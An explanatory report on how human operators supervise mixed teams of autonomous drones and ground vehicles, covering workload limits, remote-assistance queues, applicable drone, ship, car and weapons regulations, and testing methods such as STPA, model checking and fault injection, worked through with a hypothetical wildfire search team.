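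Overloaded participants reacted in two ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, missed six targets and took nearly five minutes to notice that one aircraft had stopped following its plan and was circling. Deliberately leaving some vehicles unattended therefore seems better than trying to watch them all, provided that the unattended ones are in a safe state. Operator 3 should be able to put three drones on hold with one command.

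In 2022, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, reported a larger experiment. They analysed 41 people, who each worked with four simulated aircraft to identify people and objects along possible convoy routes. Every participant tried four arrangements in five-minute missions:

| Arrangement | What the software did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found objects | Classified each one |
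| Advice | Found objects and suggested a type | Classified each one |
| Consent | Found objects and filled in a type | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Found, classified and confirmed objects | Could review and change the result |

Participants identified more targets correctly, with less stress and a lower workload, under consent and veto than under the other two levels of autonomy. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these measures. But the software was only about 92% reliable, and as its autonomy rose, more participants failed to correct its wrong labels. Under veto, they also found fewer of the objects it had missed than when they worked manually. Average scores can therefore improve even as supervisors get worse at their job of catching the software's errors.

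The OFFSET supervisor's 100 robots seem to exceed all these limits, probably because the supervisor gave orders to groups. In the fan-out formula, 100 robots working in ten groups should count as ten. This advantage shrinks when robots fail in different ways, because five robots with different faults need five separate decisions. One supervisor's success is also weak evidence about how others would cope.

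### Slow takeovers and too much trust

Taking over is slow after a long period of watching. The person has to notice the problem, work out what the vehicle is doing, choose an action and carry it out. In the early experiments on river vessels, people took over one vessel at a time and could need more than 20 seconds to do it. If Operator 3 needs 20 seconds to understand each of six drones, understanding all six takes two minutes, not counting the time to correct them.

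The radio link rarely causes most of the delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Senator Markey's office criticises the longer delay, which could matter when a car is in sudden danger. But during the blackout, cars waited in the queue for minutes, so a link a tenth of a second faster would not have helped them.

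Tesla's cars, like G1, have to slow down or stop before a person takes over. Tesla told the senator in its letter that remote staff may take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. Slowing down or stopping suits a car in a quiet street, but A1 has to circle instead.

People who watch reliable software also tend to stop checking it, which researchers call automation bias. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a fatal case from the Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The system was in a mode that gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and they did not use the veto. Excessive trust was only one of several causes, because the operators also lacked training and their displays were confusing and often wrong.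 The veto offered little protection when operators had so little time and such poor information.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares remedies using the 40-vehicle example. It shows the average number of vehicles stopped once the queue has settled, with requests arriving at three times their normal rate unless the remedy reduces that rate.

| Remedy | Vehicles stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
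| One extra operator | 20 |
| Five extra operators | 11 |
| Answers take 1 minute instead of 2 | 9 |
| Each vehicle asks half as often | 9 |
| Shorter answers and fewer requests together | 3 |

**Reserve staff** help, but the team needs many of them quickly. Doubling the staff still leaves 11 vehicles stopped, and reserves who take half an hour to log in arrive after the queue has peaked. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, who led the two older studies, calls for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that plans should also allow for overwhelmed retrieval crews. Extra remote agents cannot help a disabled car if every crew that could move it is busy.

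Grouped decisions save operators time. If 20 vehicles send requests about the same blackout, one operator can review it carefully once and answer all of them. But one wrong answer could then cause all 20 to fail, so each vehicle should still check the answer against its own surroundings. If Operator 3 orders all six drones to climb above the smoke, D2 should reject the order while A1 is directly overhead.

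Reducing the number of requests is as effective as shortening the answers, and Waymo did this by giving its cars more information about outages. However, the cars then cross more junctions without a human check, which replaces some of the risk of blocking traffic with a risk of crossing wrongly. The change also raises the level of autonomy during an emergency. The commander should therefore make it deliberately, for a marked area and a limited time, such as 30 minutes.

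**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It changes which vehicles wait but does not reduce the number stopped. In the example, a rare urgent request moved to the front waits about 24 seconds for one of the five operators to finish, compared with more than 7 minutes in the ordinary queue. The operators need to know which requests are urgent, and a car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck behind it. Emergency services need their own line to people who can move vehicles, because urgent requests cannot be answered first through a hotline with a 53-minute call.

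**Safe waiting** makes the queue less harmful but doesn't shorten it. A car waiting at the kerb may inconvenience its passenger, but one waiting in a junction can delay an ambulance. The cars in Wuhan showed this weakness when they stopped in traffic lanes. Vehicles can also send requests early. If D1 requests its next search area two minutes before finishing the present one, it can wait two minutes for a reply without stopping.

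The search team should start with safe waiting, because it still works when the operators are overloaded or out of contact. The team should add grouped decisions next, since they need no extra people. Reserve staff would be hard to find on a burning hillside, although a neighbouring fire service might lend an operator by radio.

### Does approval mean anything under load?

Keeping a human in the loop may become a formality when requests pile up. To answer 6 requests a minute, each of the five operators would have to make a decision every 50 seconds, when one normally takes 2 minutes. They could clear the queue by approving everything, and the records would still list a human decision for each request.

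Some evidence supports this worry. In one experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review, operators had become used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" of simulated aircraft, and more wrong targets were hit at higher levels of automation. A remote agent's mistaken answer can also remove a safeguard on the road. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB reports that the agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were extended, though there was no crash. The NTSB's account does not suggest that the agent was busy, so the case does not show that workload caused the error.

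One reply is that imperfect approval still catches mistakes. Rebensky and colleagues' results weakly support this, because participants left fewer wrong labels uncorrected under consent than under veto. But they had only four aircraft and short missions, so the advantage might disappear with 20 vehicles or after several hours.

Another approach is to make the decision earlier, when there is less going on, as when the commander approves the escape tracks before launch. Careful approval then is better than approval in seconds when the fire arrives, but it covers only situations that someone foresaw, which may not include a road collapsing after the plan was made.

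The remaining option is to limit how fast people may approve requests. The team could measure how long Operator 3 needs to check a proposed search area properly, and limit the requests to match. If the check takes 40 seconds, Operator 3 can approve at most 90 moves an hour, and drones still waiting for approval hover or land. This leaves some forest unsearched while hikers are missing, so the commander may decide to let the drones choose their own areas for a while. That can be reasonable, but the team should record the function as out of the loop for that period, since nobody is approving the moves.

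## What do regulations and standards require?

Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, Operator 3 would need a waiver to supervise six drones at once, or even two. Most other rules don't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. The main rules each cover one category, such as aircraft, ships, cars or weapons, so anyone operating a team of aircraft and ground vehicles has to work out their obligations from several documents, some binding and some advisory.

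| Rule and its force | After a lost link | Who can intervene | Vehicles per person | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department guide, 2021 (guidance) | Enter a safe state after a set time | The operator, where appropriate and feasible | No number | Acceptable risk in the present mode and surroundings |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition (binding within the department) | A semi-autonomous weapon may not select new targets | Commanders and operators | No number | No general definition |
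| Part 107 (US regulation) | No set response, but the drone must pose no undue hazard | The remote pilot in command | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver | No definition |
| Part 108 (US proposal) | Follow the company's lost-link procedures | The flight coordinator | As many as the person can manage safely, including in an emergency | No general definition |
| EU drone rules with the JARUS risk method (binding law, optional method) | Follow contingency or emergency procedures | The remote pilot | No general number | Nearest equivalent: under control inside the approved airspace |
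| IMO code for autonomous ships (voluntary) | Enter a fallback state | The master, aboard or ashore | No general number | A fallback state planned beforehand |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping (binding where a country applies it) | Does not arise, because the driver is aboard | The driver | One car | Stopped, with hazard lights on |

### The Defense Department's 2021 guide

The guide deals with groups of vehicles more directly than the civil rules do, but it is only guidance. Its 36 precepts include nine programmatic precepts for project managers, 12 operational precepts (OSPs) for how people use the vehicle, and 15 design precepts (DSPs) for its engineers. The US Department of Defense recommends that a project record its reasons for departing from any precept, for example by leaving out an abort function, and that the official who accepts the project's risks review the decision.

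OSP-9 calls for an operator to be able to take control of a vehicle "as appropriate and feasible". The qualification is realistic, since nobody can take over a vehicle that is out of contact. Where software is the control entity, the operator should be able to give it orders. Operator 3 could then tell G3's planner to turn back without driving G3 by hand.

Two precepts cover aborting a mission. OSP-10 contains the earlier advice to separate the abort function from AI software and perhaps from the normal command path, and DSP-8 requires the abort to end in a safe state. The vehicle may keep moving, as in one of the guide's examples, where a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft and the abort sends it to a different waypoint. DSP-8 also requires that a vehicle that ignores a valid order sent to its whole group still be able to abort individually. If D5 misses the order to clear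 the valley for a helicopter, the commander needs a way to stop D5 alone. For the search team, a separate command path should be a firm requirement, because a second order sent through the same failed radio would not reach D5 either.

DSP-10 calls for designs that minimise single faults and common causes that create high or serious risks. It ranks safeguards built into the vehicle above written procedures, because an unmanned vehicle has no crew aboard to catch a failure. Its examples include storing safety data in two areas of memory and giving each aircraft in a swarm its own redundant navigation. But redundancy inside each drone would not have protected the Melbourne show from the wind. The precept also requires a planned response to the loss of several vehicles, which is closer to what the show's crew needed.

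Under DSP-11, a vehicle that suffers a serious failure moves to a safe state chosen beforehand. That choice can go wrong. When an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, the boat entered its preset "safe" state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off as an alternative, although a boat with its engine off can drift into danger.

DSP-7 applies the same idea to a lost link. It lets the designer choose the timeout and has the control station alert the operator. DSP-11 adds that a vehicle should distinguish an unexpected loss of contact from a planned one, so G2 need not abandon its task each time it passes behind a known ridge. Under OSP-2, people should treat a vehicle that comes back into contact as unsafe until they have verified its state.

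The guide sets no limit on vehicles per operator, but DSP-3 recommends reducing and ranking the operator's tasks as the number of vehicles grows, and detecting when a controller's performance worsens. For example, the search team could alert the commander when three of Operator 3's drones have each waited more than a minute for an answer.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 has more force than the guide but a narrower scope. It is the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, so it binds military projects but would not apply to unarmed search drones. The guide cites the 2012 edition, which the department replaced in January 2023, so a project should check the guide's paragraph references against the current text.

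The 2023 edition requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every engagement. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some categories, including certain human-supervised defensive systems.

Under the US Department of Defense directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses its link, its software must not select targets that an operator had not already selected. The department's guide would also put an expiry time on approvals the operator gave earlier. This is the same principle as ending D4's permission to search once Operator 3 can no longer stop it. The department can revise the directive without new legislation, so a supplier should not treat it as permanent.

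### The one-drone limit in the United States

Part 107 is the US regulation for most commercial drones weighing under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Its section *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) bars a person from flying, or acting as remote pilot in command or visual observer for, more than one drone at a time.

If all eight of the search team's aircraft were light enough for Part 107, Operators 1 and 2 would comply and Operator 3 would not. The limit is the same at every level of autonomy, so supervising two hovering drones counts the same as flying two by joystick. It also applies only to aircraft, so Operator 1 could fly A1 and drive all four ground vehicles without breaking it, although that would probably be harder than watching two drones hover.

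The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the limit if it finds that an operation would be safe under the waiver's terms. US drone shows rely on such waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft at once. The search drones would also need a waiver to fly beyond their pilot's sight.

Part 107 requires the pilot to check the link before take-off and ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control for any reason. It does not prescribe what the drone does after losing its link, so the search team is free to choose hovering, landing or returning, without guidance from the rule.

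### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would regulate routine flights beyond the operator's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026. The rule was still not final on 3 December, so Part 107 and its waivers remained in force. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US transport department, said the final rule will be very close to the published proposal.

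Companies needing a full operating certificate would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) cites a proposed section, 108.210(b), that would limit each coordinator to the number of aircraft that person can manage safely, in emergencies as well as normal conditions. By the earlier estimates, planning for an emergency would cut Operator 3's limit from three drones to two.

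The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that the agency would assess, case by case, plans to fly several drones. Companies with lower-risk operations could fly under simpler permits that limit fleet size. That limit does not determine one person's workload, because a company with 20 drones might employ one coordinator or ten.

Each company would have to show that it had adequate radio coverage and procedures for lost communications. It would also report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication to the FAA. If the reports include exact times and places, they could show how often one cause affects several drones, which is what β represents in the earlier calculations.

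Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some circumstances a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drones. A helicopter crew picking up a hiker should therefore check that its transmitter works. The drones need to detect the broadcast themselves, because they may have to give way when nobody can reach them by radio.

Drone operators have objected that the proposal would limit coordinators to giving high-level commands through automated systems (DLA Piper, 2025). This would suit the six search drones, since "land at site 2" is probably safer than steering by joystick over a slow link, but it would suit A1 badly because Operator 1 flies it by hand. DLA Piper also reports that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so a team with mixed levels of autonomy could lose the route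 that now allows manual control.

Training is also in dispute. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA, quoted by DroneXL (2025), reasons that the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. Pilot Institute, a training company, replied that US aircraft dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, while coordinators would face no standard test. It wants coordinators to hold a remote pilot certificate with an extra rating, according to another DroneXL article (2025).

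Pilot Institute sells pilot training, so it would benefit from such a requirement, but the sudden failures at the drone shows support its point. Part 108 would still require companies to train their coordinators. An independent test would matter most for those who supervise many aircraft.

### The European risk method

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 requires an authorisation, based on a risk assessment of the particular flight, for most drone flights outside its low-risk category. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, as one way to do this assessment. JARUS documents have no legal force of their own, and an operator may propose another method. EASA uses SORA version 2.5, according to Travel Extra's *FAA and EASA approach convergence of BVLOS drone regulation* (2026).

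In outline, the method works like this:

1. The operator describes the flight and the block of airspace that the drone will stay inside.
2. The drone's size and speed and the number of people below give a ground-risk score, which measures such as a parachute can lower.
3. The chance of meeting a crewed aircraft gives an air-risk class from a to d.
4. Together these give an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level demands stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures.
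5. The operator shows that the drone is sufficiently unlikely to escape into neighbouring areas.

For example, a ground score of 3 and air class b give level II. If firefighting aircraft move into the valley and raise the air class to c, the level rises to IV, even though the drone and its operator stay the same. A level that changes with the risk fits a wildfire better than a fixed limit, but the team has to foresee the change when it applies for the authorisation.

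SORA also distinguishes a fault from a loss of control, so an aircraft with a fault can be in an acceptable condition while still flying. If D4 loses its link and flies its planned route home inside its approved airspace, the operation is still under control and contingency procedures apply. If D4 leaves that airspace unpredictably, emergency procedures apply, which may include ending the flight.

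The method is weaker on teams because its target, about one death on the ground per million flight hours, applies to each aircraft separately. Six drones flying together log six flight hours every hour, so each could meet the target while the group posed six times the risk of one drone per hour of searching. A per-aircraft figure also does not show the chance that smoke brings down all six at once.

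Autonomy Global's *Global Standards, Open Source, Risk and the Forging the New Digital Airspace* raises the concern that SORA and Part 108 could become incompatible parallel systems. At a conference in September 2026, FAA and EASA officials discussed convergence, which Travel Extra describes as equivalent safety outcomes and compatible standards, without identical rules. Shared evidence would help manufacturers, but it would not settle how many drones one person can take back control of in an emergency, because neither system specifies a number.

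### Ships and cars

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships is voluntary, with a mandatory version scheduled to take effect in 2032. The code relies on an operational envelope, the conditions in which a ship can operate safely with its present equipment and crew. A ship that can no longer stay inside its envelope enters a preplanned fallback state. Losing the link to shore might put a ship outside its envelope in a busy strait but not in open sea. The right fallback state also depends on location, since a ship can anchor in shallow water but not in mid-ocean.

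The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. SOLAS generally excludes warships and cargo ships of under 500 gross tonnage, so the code would not cover the small US Navy boats that collided and capsized a towboat in 2025.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. The system warns the driver when the driver needs to take over, and if there is no response, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, it travels about 360 metres in that time. Some drivers may need more than ten seconds to take over, so the car must be able to stop without their help.

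The regulation binds only countries that apply it, and neither the United States nor China does. It also depends on a driver in the car, so it offers little guidance on driverless taxis. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Its draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on one prescribed manoeuvre. Even after adoption, it would apply only in countries that chose to apply it.

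### China's response to the Wuhan stoppage

Chinese regulators responded to the stopped taxis in Wuhan by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses after Baidu Apollo Go*. China was issuing licences again by July 2026, The Straits Times reports.

Suspending new licences keeps fleets from growing during an investigation, but it doesn't change how the cars already on the road respond to a failure. China also resumed licensing before anyone had published the cause of the stoppage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new licences require a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane.

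### What the rules leave out for mixed teams

The rules assign responsibility to roles such as remote pilot in command, operations supervisor, master or driver, and the search commander may hold none of these. Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command has final authority over the flight, so Operator 1 should refuse an order from the commander to descend into smoke. The commander can still reassign A1, but the new pilot would have the same duty to refuse. A team needs to agree on who has the final say before launch, because an argument over the radio would take time that A1 may not have.

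Nobody counts the combined workload either. If Operator 3 is approved to supervise six drones and then takes over G2, the approval still allows all six drones. The rules for road vehicles are unlikely to apply to a small robot on a closed forest track. Operator 3 could therefore be within every applicable limit and still have too much to do.

Separate approvals can also miss conflicts between fallbacks. A regulator might accept "return to the landing pad" for each of the eight aircraft without noticing that the last two would run out of power while waiting to land. The US guide comes closest to covering this. Under OSP-7, planners should consider collisions during recovery, and another precept requires a complete account of every vehicle's status until the mission ends. But the guide does not define a safe state for the whole team, so the commander has to define one.

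### Fixed ratios or performance requirements?

A fixed ratio of vehicles to operators is easy to enforce because an inspector can count Operator 3's drones. Watching Operator 3 on a quiet afternoon would not show the inspector whether Operator 3 could cope if all six drones lost their cameras. A fixed ratio also makes it harder for a company to save on wages by gradually giving each operator more vehicles, which matters when companies keep their rates of remote help secret, as the self-driving firms did.

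Clear numbers can also help companies. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the Part 108 proposal for promising "scalable" operations without defining them, and suggests a definition based on controlling at least 50 drones at once. That would be clearer, but it would describe what a system can do in good conditions, and a safety limit also has to hold when conditions are bad.

Critics of fixed ratios argue that the number of vehicles is a poor measure of workload. The OFFSET supervisor handled 100 robots in groups, while a single damaged aircraft can take up a pilot's whole attention. Specialists have not settled the matter, and a NASA working group has discussed the effects "(or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload. Commercial UAV News reports that part of the group is now trying to close gaps in the rules for flying several aircraft beyond the operator's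 sight.

Tempest Droneworx, which tested its own control software in a project for the FAA, argues that one pilot could safely direct several drones much as an air traffic controller directs several aircraft. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The comparison is also generous because, unlike the drones, most of the controller's aircraft have pilots aboard who can deal with a failure.

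Fixed rules also become outdated. Meachum told FedScoop that the transport department wanted to avoid a rule so prescriptive that it would block new technology within a few years. A performance requirement avoids this problem, but "no more than can be managed safely" means little until someone specifies which emergency the operator must handle, how much time is allowed and what evidence is required. Without those details, the company decides how many drones are safe, and it has a financial incentive to assign more to each operator.

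The two approaches work better together. Part 107 already roughly combines them, since the limit is one drone unless the FAA accepts a case for more. A regulator could keep that default and write a higher number into each approval, based on how long the vehicles can wait safely and how long each takes to recover. If the search drones can hover for 12 minutes and Operator 3 needs 2 minutes for each, the limit is six. If smoke cuts the safe wait to 6 minutes, the limit falls to three. An inspector could check either number, and the company could qualify for a higher one by making its drones safer to leave alone. The limit should cover every vehicle an operator supervises, so that Operator 3 has to hand over some drones before taking on G2.

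## How can a command structure be tested before it is relied on?

A limit of six drones for Operator 3 depends on how long each drone can wait safely and how long Operator 3 needs to recover it. A crew could measure both times with one drone on a calm afternoon, but the results might not apply when smoke, a failing radio and a tired operator coincide. The crew cannot try every such combination.

### Why testers cannot try everything

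Suppose each of the 12 vehicles has four modes: travelling, working, waiting and returning. The number of mode combinations is:

4^12 = 16,777,216

A crew that tested one combination a minute without a break would need about 32 years to try them all. If each vehicle's link can also be up or down, the number of combinations rises to about 69 billion, before counting timing, weather or any other fault. The US Department of Defense warns that a finite amount of testing is not certain to reveal every outcome of an autonomous function, and that the effort of verification may become prohibitive.

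Testers can choose a few dozen missions that together cover every pair of modes in every pair of vehicles, because each mission tests one combination of modes for each of the 66 pairs of vehicles. This would expose many conflicts between two vehicles but, like the pairwise checks of fallbacks, could miss the queue at the landing pad.

Success in a sample of trials also proves less than it seems to. If a team fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

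highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. Showing that a system meets the European risk method's target of about one death per million flight hours would take 3 million flight hours without a death. Eight aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would need 128 years to reach that total.

The trials also have to be independent and relevant. If all 12 vehicles complete 25 missions, the team has 300 vehicle-missions but only 25 trials of an event that disables every vehicle at once, so the limit for that event is about 12%. If the radio worked throughout, none of those missions tested the lost-link fallback.

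### What each method can establish

| Method | What engineers examine | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who controls what | How control could become unsafe, even with nothing broken | How likely each hazard is |
| Model checking | The simplified logic of handovers and modes | That no sequence of steps in the model breaks a rule | Whether the real software matches the model |
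| Simulation with injected faults | The control software with simulated vehicles | How the team responds to thousands of chosen faults | Faults and surroundings missing from the simulator |
| Hardware tests | Real radios and computers on a bench | Real delays and responses | Terrain, weather and people under pressure |
| Live trials | The whole team in the field | How people and vehicles perform together | Rare failures |
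| Safety case | All the evidence together | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Hazards that nobody thought of |

The order matters because the cheaper methods show which faults are worth the cost of a live trial.

### Working one hazard through STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an operator who approves or denies plans made by software for several aircraft. The analysis identified 130 ways control could go wrong, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. In one scenario, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking it. In another, a request becomes urgent while it waits for approval,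 and nothing alerts the operator.

The same four steps apply to a hazard in the search team. D4's link is failing, and Operator 3 lowers D4's level of autonomy by switching it to manual steering.

In step 1, the team defines the losses it wants to avoid, which are injuring anyone, losing D4 or leaving a hiker unfound. It also defines the hazard, which is D4 moving while neither a person nor its autopilot is steering it.

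**The second step is to draw the control loop.** Operator 3's commands pass through the control station and the radio to D4. D4 sends its position, mode, link quality and video back the same way. Operator 3 acts on a mental picture of D4 that may be out of date.

**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** STPA considers four ways in which an order can be unsafe:

| Type | Example for the order "switch to manual steering" |
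|---|---|
| Not given | Operator 3 leaves D4 on its pattern after its obstacle sensor fails |
| Given | Operator 3 switches D4 to manual while its link is failing |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Operator 3 switches D4 to manual before it has stopped to hover |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply to a single order, but the steering that follows can stop in mid-turn |

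**Step 4: find the causes.** Operator 3 has an understandable reason to give the order, since a failing link makes the video stutter and a stuttering video can look like a drone flying badly. Several design faults could make the mistake more likely or more harmful:

- The screen shows the link's average strength over the past minute, so a sudden drop hardly registers.
- Video still arrives from D4, but few commands reach it.
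- D4 switches to manual, but its confirmation is lost, so Operator 3 thinks it is still flying itself.
- D4 keeps the five-second timeout that suits supervised flight. At 10 metres per second, it would follow the last steering command for 50 metres.

These causes lead to a two-part requirement. D4 must refuse manual steering unless it is hovering and heartbeats have arrived steadily in both directions for ten seconds. If it refuses, it keeps its present level of autonomy and reports why. Because the link can still fail just after passing this check, D4 must also switch to a one-second timeout as it enters manual mode, and stop and hover if the timeout expires.

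Engineers send the order once per run, changing the time by a tenth of a second between runs, from ten seconds before the link fails to ten seconds after. This takes 201 runs. They run the full set three times, with the failure affecting commands only, reports only or both, for a total of 603 runs. In every run, D4 must either reject the order or stop within 20 metres of where it received the last steering command. That limit allows 10 metres of travel during the timeout and 10 for braking at 5 metres per second squared. With the old timeout, D4 would need 60 metres to stop and would fail the test.

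Johnson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after each design change, because a remedy can introduce a new hazard. In this example, D4 might reject manual steering when Operator 3 needs to keep it away from a power line. D4 should therefore accept an order to stop and hover even over a poor link, since it can carry out that order without further commands. The analysts should also consider combinations of two people's actions, such as Operator 3 giving up control of D4 just before Operator 2 rejects the handover.

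STPA found this problem in a case where only the radio had failed. It doesn't estimate how likely the problem is, and its list of causes depends on what the analysts think of.

### Checking every step of a handover

A model checker is software that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led to it, which engineers can replay.

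For D6's handover from Operator 3 to Operator 2, one rule might be that D6 never obeys two operators at once, which the record on board D6 satisfies. Another might be that D6 never goes more than 31 seconds without an active controller or a fallback. The checker would find that losing the message to take control breaks the second rule, unless D6 has a 30-second lease followed by a fallback. Testers might need to run many live handovers before that message happened to be lost.

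The 16.8 million mode combinations are also less daunting for a computer. At a million a second, it could check them all in 17 seconds. If vehicles of the same type are interchangeable, the checker needs to know only how many are in each mode. The six drones then have 84 distinct combinations, the four ground vehicles 35 and the two aircraft 10:

84 × 35 × 10 = 29,400

Timers and messages in transit quickly increase the number of states a model checker must explore, so engineers usually check the handover and mode logic separately from the details of flight. The US Department of Defense asks designers to prevent hazardous mode combinations and transitions, and a model checker can test the logic against a written list of both.

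The result is a proof about the model, so it can miss faults that depend on details the model leaves out. A model of the Nogales ground station that recorded which console had control, but not the positions of the levers, would have passed even though the real aircraft lost engine power.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. In a simulator, engineers can cut D4's link in mid-turn, freeze Operator 3's screen or shift the shared map by 40 metres, thousands of times without danger. They should also inject shared faults, such as blinding all six drones in the same second, because spare vehicles help least against these faults and tests that disable one vehicle at a time would miss them.

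Success in simulation shows only that a command structure works under the simulated conditions. Johnson and colleagues point out that simulations reveal only what someone set out to test, and are often built with fixed teams, simple physics and reliable automation. A simulation of the Melbourne drone show using the wind measured on the ground would probably have looked safe, because the wind was stronger higher up. The US Department of Defense requires the simulations it uses for purchasing decisions to be verified, validated and accredited. For the search team, that would include comparing simulated and measured stopping distances, radio dropouts and landing times.

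Hardware tests replace some of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers can put D4's computer and radio on a bench, feed them simulated flight data and weaken the signal. At a minute each, the 603 runs would take about ten hours. A similar sweep might have exposed the Fire Scout's fault, which apparently depended on exactly when a command arrived. Engineers would be unlikely to hit the right moment by cutting the link a few times in flight.

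Bench tests cannot reproduce ridges, gusts or disagreements between operators, so the team still needs flight tests. It could repeat the worst few dozen cases over empty ground, with a safety pilot on a separate link. It should record every time the safety pilot steps in and count that mission as a failure of the command structure, even if D4 lands undamaged.

### What field trials have measured

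Most published trials of mixed or multiple vehicles show that a team can do its task. Far fewer show what happens when something fails.

Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft. Two industry groups supplied competing versions of the swarm, and the trials let the Army judge how well these versions completed "representative battlefield tasks". The announcement does not say how many links were lost, how many fallbacks failed or how often operators intervened. More trials are planned for 2026 and 2027, so the Army could still collect these figures.

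Eight weeks is long enough to learn a lot about how often a fallback fails. If the Army had flown four times a day, five days a week, and cut a link once in each flight, it would have tested the fallback 160 times. If the fallback had never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 2% by the rule of three.

In an earlier trial for Dstl, three operators managed 20 drones, which made more than 220 sorties in two weeks (Janes, 2021). Dstl called the result "an operationally relevant capability". If the drones flew 20 at a time, 220 sorties would amount to only 11 group flights. Even if every sortie had succeeded, failures that disable the whole group could still occur in as many as about a quarter of group flights.

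Other trials were mainly about connecting different systems. Unmanned Warrior, a Royal Navy demonstration in October 2016, brought together more than 50 vehicles, sensors and systems. In one part, Hell Bay 4, ten robots from several manufacturers worked together under the sea, on the surface and in the air, according to Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Forces* (2017). One command station managed them, and a drone relayed messages from the boats. Landing the drone mid-mission would have shown how the system coped without its relay, but the article, which relies heavily on the software's supplier, does not mention such a test. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes data sharing between British, American and Australian swarms as the biggest achievement of its 2026 warfighting experiment.

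HFM-170, a NATO research group, concentrated on the people controlling the vehicles. Draper and van Breda's *Introduction* (2012) to its final report lists 15 demonstrations in eight countries, many of them live. They covered problems that matter to the search team, including handing over vehicles, sharing authority, switching between ground vehicles and measuring workload. The group set out to identify and demonstrate successful methods, so its work is useful for finding designs worth testing further but gives little evidence of how often they fail.

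A Norwegian training programme comes closer to testing failure. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) used a version of STPA to study operators managing up to three drones. The five-day course included a day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. The drones' fallbacks worked reliably when links failed or batteries ran low. The operators had more trouble, particularly when switching between directing the mission and looking after the vehicles. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, and they missed some alerts because alerts were so frequent.

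The analysis concentrated on two sessions on one day, and wind cut one of them short, so it cannot give a failure rate. But it shows why testing the vehicles' fallbacks is not enough to test the command structure. Stensrud and colleagues also found that their simulator lacked real time pressure and social stress, which limits how well teamwork learned there carries over to live flights.

A trial of the search team should therefore report safety separately from task performance (the area searched and hikers found), because a team could find every hiker and still handle faults badly. To judge safety, the commander needs to know how many faults the testers caused, how long each took to detect, whether all 12 vehicles reached a safe state, and how long people took to regain control.

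### Putting the evidence together

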